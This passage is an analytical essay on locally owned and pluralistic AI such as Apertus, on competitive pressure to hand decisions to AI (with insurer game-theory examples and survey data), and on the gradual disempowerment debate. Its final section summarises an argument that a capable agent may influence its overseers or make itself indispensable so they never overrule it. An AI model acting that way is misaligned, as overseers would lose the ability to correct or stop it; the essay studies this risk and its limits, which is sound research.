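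The owner of a model can set limits on its use in advance. For example, a language community could have people translate a randomly chosen tenth of its documents from scratch and compare the results with the model's. This would preserve some skilled work, supply new human text and reveal errors. A foreign supplier could offer the same arrangement, but the community could not insist on it. Where voters control the owner, as when a canton owns the model, people who lose work can at least complain to someone who can change the policy.

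### How far behind they are, and what exit is worth

The argument for local ownership is that it lets people leave a supplier, bargain with it or refuse a system altogether. This only works if the local alternative is good enough to use.

Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimates that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it launched, Ibrahim reports. The Apertus team's own figures also show its original 70-billion-parameter model well behind open-weight models of similar size, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Openness explains part of the gap. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore points out that a truly open developer probably can't use some data, which affects the model's performance. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, says the team never meant to rival ChatGPT and sees the model as a foundation for others to adapt.

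The gap has affected adoption unevenly. People have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but Lavrovsky knows of only about 70 outside deployments, along with over 100 derivative versions, though there may be many others. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's national languages or for sensitive documents. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested it in ZüriCityGPT, which answers residents' questions about the city, but has not yet used it in client projects. Liip found version 1.5, released in July 2026, more useful and more willing to decline when it lacked information. But Apertus still trailed commercial models on faithfulness (whether the sources support every part of an answer), Liip's most important criterion. One wrong answer about Zurich's population arose partly because the search software had failed to pick the latest source.

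Low use also slows improvement, because developers learn from how people use a model. Even so, the developers trained version 1.5 substantially further, adding 4 trillion tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that they are already training the next version, due in 2027, with a focus on programming, mathematics and agents. Leading developers will presumably have improved their models by then too.

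A weaker model can still give its owner bargaining power. Suppose a foreign AI service is worth 1 million francs a year to a public office. A local model would provide 700,000 francs' worth and cost 200,000 to run, for a net gain of 500,000. The foreign supplier then can't charge more than 500,000 without losing the customer, so the local model limits the price even if the office never switches to it. If the local model falls further behind and is worth only 300,000, the supplier can charge up to 900,000. Once the local model is worth less than it costs to run, it no longer helps the office bargain over price.

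Besides price, another reason to keep an alternative is that access to foreign AI isn't guaranteed. Imanol Schlag, who helps lead the Apertus project, uses this argument to justify it, and Blick gives the example of Anthropic blocking Claude in June because of US export controls. A local model that is two years behind may be a very good substitute when the foreign service stops, even if it is a poor one the rest of the time. More than ten providers now offer Apertus, including the Swiss companies Swisscom and Infomaniak, so people could still use it if one provider failed.

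In Ticino, Artificialy replaced Mixtral with Apertus in its translation tool, which shows that switching models is possible for one task. The switch was fairly easy because the company could already run both models on local machines. An office that depends on a closed foreign model for many tasks should practise switching before it has to. Every few months, it could send a random sample of 200 real requests through a local model, have staff judge both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, and record which tasks would fail. It should also try working for a day without any model, because an office that can no longer do the work without AI can change suppliers but can't stop using AI.

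## Competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI

An office that has practised working without AI may still hand its decisions to a model because the model is cheaper or because a rival has already done so. Making the model more representative may not weaken those reasons. Anyone judging a proposal for pluralistic AI should therefore check whether it changes anyone's reasons to delegate, which means handing over a decision and not only a task. For example, an insurer delegates when it lets a model decide which claims to pay, but not when it only has the model draft its letters.

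### Why firms and states delegate

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to delegate decisions to AI. Suppose one insurer employs people to decide claims for storm damage and its rival uses AI. The rival can settle a claim in minutes. After a bad storm it can run more copies of its system, while the first insurer needs months to hire and train staff. Investors will tend to prefer the firm that can grow faster. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to eventually make better decisions than people about matters such as investments and supply chains, so a firm that insists on strict human oversight could become uncompetitive.

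The law adds to the difference in cost between employees and AI systems. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards for their staff, but they face few comparable requirements when they use AI. Suppose a claims handler earns 40,000 a year and costs the insurer another 10,000 in contributions. An AI service priced at 45,000 costs more than her salary, but the insurer still saves 5,000 by switching.

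Merely expecting automation can weaken the human alternative. If the insurer plans to automate claims in five years, it has little reason to train new handlers now, and young people have little reason to choose the job. After five years it has too few good handlers, so automation looks necessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment".

They expect states to delegate for similar reasons. A state that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind one that gives AI more power. AI can apply a policy consistently and around the clock, probably at a lower long-term cost than officials. It also gives rulers more control, because AI systems that work as intended don't take bribes, build their own power base or refuse orders for reasons of conscience.

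Most of these reasons have nothing to do with whose values the AI follows. An insurer can copy a claims system just as easily whether or not the system's values are representative, and it pays no social security contributions either way. Rulers who want more control are an exception. A model that gives serious weight to citizens' views is less useful to them, so they would probably buy a different one.

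### A game with two insurers

Suppose two insurers each choose whether to keep having people decide claims or delegate those decisions to AI. The table shows one firm's yearly profit in millions.

| | Rival keeps human decisions | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps human decisions | 10 | 5 |
| Firm delegates | 13 | 8 |

A firm earns 3 more by delegating, whatever its rival does (13 instead of 10 if the rival doesn't delegate, 8 instead of 5 if it does). This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms delegate and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if neither had.

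Now a developer offers a representative AI that judges claims as policyholders would want. Customers like it, which adds v to the profit of any firm that delegates to it. Delegating therefore earns a firm 3 + v more than keeping human decisions, and a fine stops it only if the fine exceeds that amount. The more customers like the AI, the larger the fine must be. If v is 1, the fine needed rises from just over 3 million to just over 4 million.

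A representative AI also gives the firms less reason to accept a ban on delegation. Without a representative AI, each firm would gain 2 from a ban that covered both, but with v at 1, each would gain only 1. Once v exceeds 2, the firms earn more when both delegate than when neither does, so they have reason to lobby against a ban.

Evasion raises the necessary penalty further. If inspectors catch only one in four delegating firms, the fine has to exceed four times the gain, or 16 million when v is 1. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it.

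The game doesn't show that delegation is bad. Customers who value the representative AI get something they want, and the profits don't include whatever society loses when fewer people can decide claims or overturn a decision. The game also assumes that the two firms are identical, care only about profit, know the payoffs and choose once, at the same time. It assigns v only to firms that delegate.

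The assumption that firms choose only once matters a lot. Suppose the insurers face the same choice every year, with some chance each year that the market continues for another. Each keeps human decisions as long as the other always has, and delegates permanently once the other delegates. If the chance of another year is 60 percent, the market lasts 2.5 years on average, and a firm that keeps human decisions earns an average total of 25. A firm that delegates at the start earns 13 in the first year and 8 a year afterwards, which also averages 25 in total. If the chance of another year is above 60 percent, keeping human decisions earns more.

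| Value of representative AI (v) | Extra profit from delegating | Profit for each firm if both delegate | Chance of another year at which restraint breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 60% |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 80% |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | No chance is high enough |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | No chance is high enough |

Even without a regulator, rivals that compete repeatedly can therefore resist the pressure to hand decisions to AI, but a representative AI makes their cooperation less stable. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson says that the rivalry between leading states and AI companies is very likely a repeated game that allows lasting cooperation, and that AI could help the rivals coordinate. Each rival would still have to see whether the other has delegated, which is hard from outside when a person signs off every decision but changes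 none of them.

### How far firms have delegated

Surveys suggest that software is involved in many management decisions, but they provide much less evidence of how often it decides alone. Most of the recent official figures concern *algorithmic management*, the use of software to automate or support tasks such as instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers.

The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) compared several European surveys and found that their results differ widely. OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, from the trade union body that advises the OECD, gives adoption rates from that survey. Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews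 on a study by the research agency Visionary Analytics for the European Commission.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| European survey of enterprises, 2024 | Firms that use algorithmic management | 14.5% |
| Visionary Analytics | Workplaces that automate decisions managers used to make | About 25% |
| European survey of working conditions, 2024 | Workers affected by algorithmic management | 42.3% |
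| Eurobarometer | Workers affected by algorithmic management | 51.3% |
| OECD, European countries | Firms that use the tools, on average | 79% |
| OECD, United States | Firms that use the tools | 90% |

Survey figures range from 14.5 to 90 percent, so people can quote them to support or dismiss the idea that AI already runs the workplace. EPRS explains that the surveys differ in wording and in whether they count firms or workers, and that the OECD uses a broader definition. The Visionary Analytics figure comes closest to measuring delegation because it is based on a question about decisions, but it counts a workplace that automates one minor decision the same as one that automates most of them.

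According to EPRS, most current systems assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions, though they often make work more intense even with human oversight. In the OECD survey, managers said that the tools improved their decisions, which fits the argument from competition, but complained that accountability was unclear. Both survey findings rest on managers' own impressions.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 percent of firms used AI, up from 58 percent in 2022. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that about 55 percent of uses involved some automated decision-making. In roughly 13 percent of all uses, the system could make a range of decisions alone but needed a person for critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2 percent of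 uses were fully autonomous, and most uses were in areas with a small impact on the firm or its customers.

The share of AI uses that run without human approval can understate how many decisions have been handed to AI. Suppose a bank uses AI for 50 tasks. In each of 49 tasks, the AI makes 1,000 decisions a year and a person approves every one. In the remaining task, it blocks suspicious card payments a million times a year without approval. Only 2 percent of the tasks are autonomous, but they account for about 95 percent of the decisions.

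The survey also dates from November 2024, so it can't show the effect of newer AI agents. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still relies on the 75 percent figure while regulators prepare an update. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) says that the 2026 survey covers agents and that results should appear by the end of the year. Company experiments such as Anthropic's marketplace, where agents traded employees' belongings without asking for approval, show that people can delegate whole negotiations. But Anthropic reported its own results, and an experiment with 69 volunteers at an AI company doesn't show how common such delegation is.

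The figures are consistent with the early stages of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, but also with a future in which most software only gives advice. They don't show that firms delegated because their rivals did. Better evidence would come from asking the same firms the same question every year and checking whether delegation grows faster where competition is stronger.

### How representative AI could slow delegation

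Supporters of pluralistic AI can reply that the game leaves out the ways representative systems might benefit the public, for example by helping people agree on rules, much as an AI mediator has helped small groups find statements they could all endorse. If the public agreed that a person must decide every rejected claim, the legislature could set a penalty above 3 + v for all insurers at once. This requires an authority that covers every competitor, can detect hidden delegation, and acts before the insurers lose their skilled staff. Voters also have to want the rule, and they may not if they like the representative AI.

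A national rule doesn't bind foreign rivals. If only one insurer's government imposes the penalty, that insurer keeps humans making its decisions and earns 5, while its foreign competitor delegates and earns 13 + v. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the strongest economies could end up in the countries whose people have the least influence. They therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, though possibly important ones, and say the limits' success depends on international coordination.

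Faithful AI representatives might not achieve that coordination. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of the disempowerment paper says that even fully aligned personal representatives won't necessarily solve collective action problems, but adds that this is uncertain. It depends on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. The co-author imagines several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. But they might also compete to be the first to commit to a position they can't abandon, and the less sophisticated ones might reject a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of losing out later.

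A representative model could also refuse certain roles, such as making the final decision to reject a claim. Suppose the best model refuses, and a firm that delegates to the next best model earns 2 less than it would have with the best one. The firm still earns 1 more than it would by keeping human decisions. Refusal by one model stops delegation only if the best remaining model earns the firm at least 3 less than the one that refuses would have. Otherwise, nearly every supplier has to refuse, and a law would ensure that more reliably than company policies, which can change in an update.

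The model also has to recognise when it is making the decision. If the insurer asks only for a recommendation, but its software carries out every recommendation automatically, the request doesn't show that the model's answer will be final. A supplier would need access to the insurer's records to find out how the recommendations are used.

Representative AI could instead make it easier for customers to demand human-run services. If a user wants a person to judge her insurance claims, her assistant could find insurers that offer this and combine her request with those of other customers. If demand for human decisions adds h to the profit of a firm that keeps them, delegating earns a firm only 3 + v − h more than not delegating. When v is 1, firms prefer to keep human decisions only if h exceeds 4.

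Customer demand can preserve human decisions only if customers can check that a person really decides and some insurer still employs people who know how. If only richer customers can pay for a human decision, other customers lose access to one. Residents whose only provider is a housing office can't switch to a competitor, so they need a vote or a legal right to secure human decisions.

Developers could also choose which firms benefit from v. Suppose the representative model only advises human claims handlers, but improves profits as much as it would if it made the decisions itself. Every firm that uses it then gains v, whether or not it delegates. Delegating to another AI earns a firm 3 more if it can keep the adviser for other work. A developer could instead write a licence that withdraws the adviser from firms that delegate. Delegating would then earn only 3 − v more, so firms would do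 better to keep human decisions if v were above 3. This would work only as long as no rival offered an equally good model without the condition.

### Objections to the disempowerment argument

The game treats people as customers who accept whatever the firms choose. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes a similar criticism of the disempowerment argument. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that reinforces the loss of human influence but none that slows it, and treat society as a passive recipient of technology.

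Jedlička argues that people act on what they expect AI to do to them. He compares this to a bank run, where customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Similarly, the expectation of mass unemployment could produce strikes, new parties or violence well before AI could replace most workers. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social development caused by the expectation of a technological breakthrough.

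Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better able to organise because many are highly skilled professionals. He also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world, because the European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social security may soften the shock, and China's Communist Party can control deployment more tightly.

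Resistance can change the result of the game. A strike that costs a delegating insurer 5 million a year outweighs its gain as long as v is below 2. But Jedlička acknowledges that his examples are analogies and that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who would defend the AI industry's expansion because their jobs depend on it, so conflict could speed up delegation as well as slow it.

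Kulveit and colleagues give a partial answer in the original paper, arguing that unions lose leverage when an employer can replace strikers with AI, and that a state with advanced AI might predict and stop protests before they have any effect. If they are right, resistance is most effective while firms and governments still need people. The timing of any rule therefore matters, and successful early protests wouldn't refute the longer-term argument.

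In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of this scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. Even if nobody earns wages, somebody will own the companies, and owners can have AI invest for them. Governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. The heads of the leading states and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

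He also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, he argues, so an aligned AI might look after their interests better, and refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. He adds that because the change is gradual, people could study the problem as it develops and respond with the help of better AI.

A co-author of the paper replied that much depends on whom the AI is aligned to. An AI that serves a ministry may faithfully pursue the ministry's interests while the minister merely approves its work. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has little say in what taxes it collects or how the government spends the money. Another participant pointed out that English kings lost their power through a process that included a civil war and a beheading. The example therefore shows that rulers can keep formal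 power after losing real power, but it is weaker evidence that this can happen unnoticed.

Another co-author doubted that the few people at the top would coordinate. Some might accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a century and left everything to AI afterwards, which would push others to do the same to keep up. Even if they wanted to cooperate, there is often no obviously fair way to divide the gains.

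Davidson's objection matters a great deal for estimating the risk of human extinction, but less for a population that wants to steer its own institutions. If only a few company owners and officials keep control, humans remain in charge, but most people have lost collective control. Davidson accepts that ordinary competition could concentrate power in this way without anyone trying to seize it. His point about misalignment is also a reason to be careful with the representative AI in the game. If v comes from customers' trust, and the AI doesn't deserve that trust, v encourages firms to delegate to a system that will fail them.

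### Losing the override without a competitor

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that people could lose control to an AI even without competitive pressure. Clark considers a single, highly capable agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare. Such an agent has no reason to eliminate people, but they can still stop it or change its goal. If the agent regards its goal as settled, it will treat that possibility as a risk to the goal and have an incentive to make people less likely to intervene, for example by becoming indispensable or by influencing the few who can override it. In the extreme case, people keep a formal right to overrule the agent but never effectively use it.

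A goal that adds up everybody's welfare gives human oversight little protection, because the overseers are usually a tiny part of the population. If ten regulators oversee an agent that serves ten million people, a loss of autonomy for the regulators barely changes the total. A pluralistic agent can have the same weakness, since it might weigh the utilities of all ten million people exactly as they would wish and still treat an intervention by the regulators as a loss.

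Clark sets out several conditions under which the argument fails:

- The agent treats people's autonomy as a limit it may not cross, and not as one benefit to weigh against others.
- Its account of welfare counts being subject to unaccountable power as a harm to everybody, so influencing ten regulators harms all ten million people.
- It is uncertain about its goal, or expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, and so values their interventions.
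- Influencing the overseers would cost more than it gained, in which case the agent does best to comply.

The argument is theoretical, and Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common agents with settled goals are. The incentive also weakens as interventions become rarer, because the agent has less to gain from preventing them. Clark therefore doesn't claim that the agent would inevitably eliminate human control.

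Even so, the argument covers a risk that a rule against competitive delegation would not address. If the two insurers merged, they would no longer compete, but an agent that ran all their claims could still have a reason to discourage people from overruling it. A developer who says that an agent serves everyone's welfare should therefore explain how the agent responds to correction, and let outsiders test this in cases where the overseers are right and cases where they are wrong. Overseers also need information from sources the agent doesn't control. If the insurer's managers stop overturning the agent's decisions, they should be able to check whether it is still making mistakes that they don't hear about.
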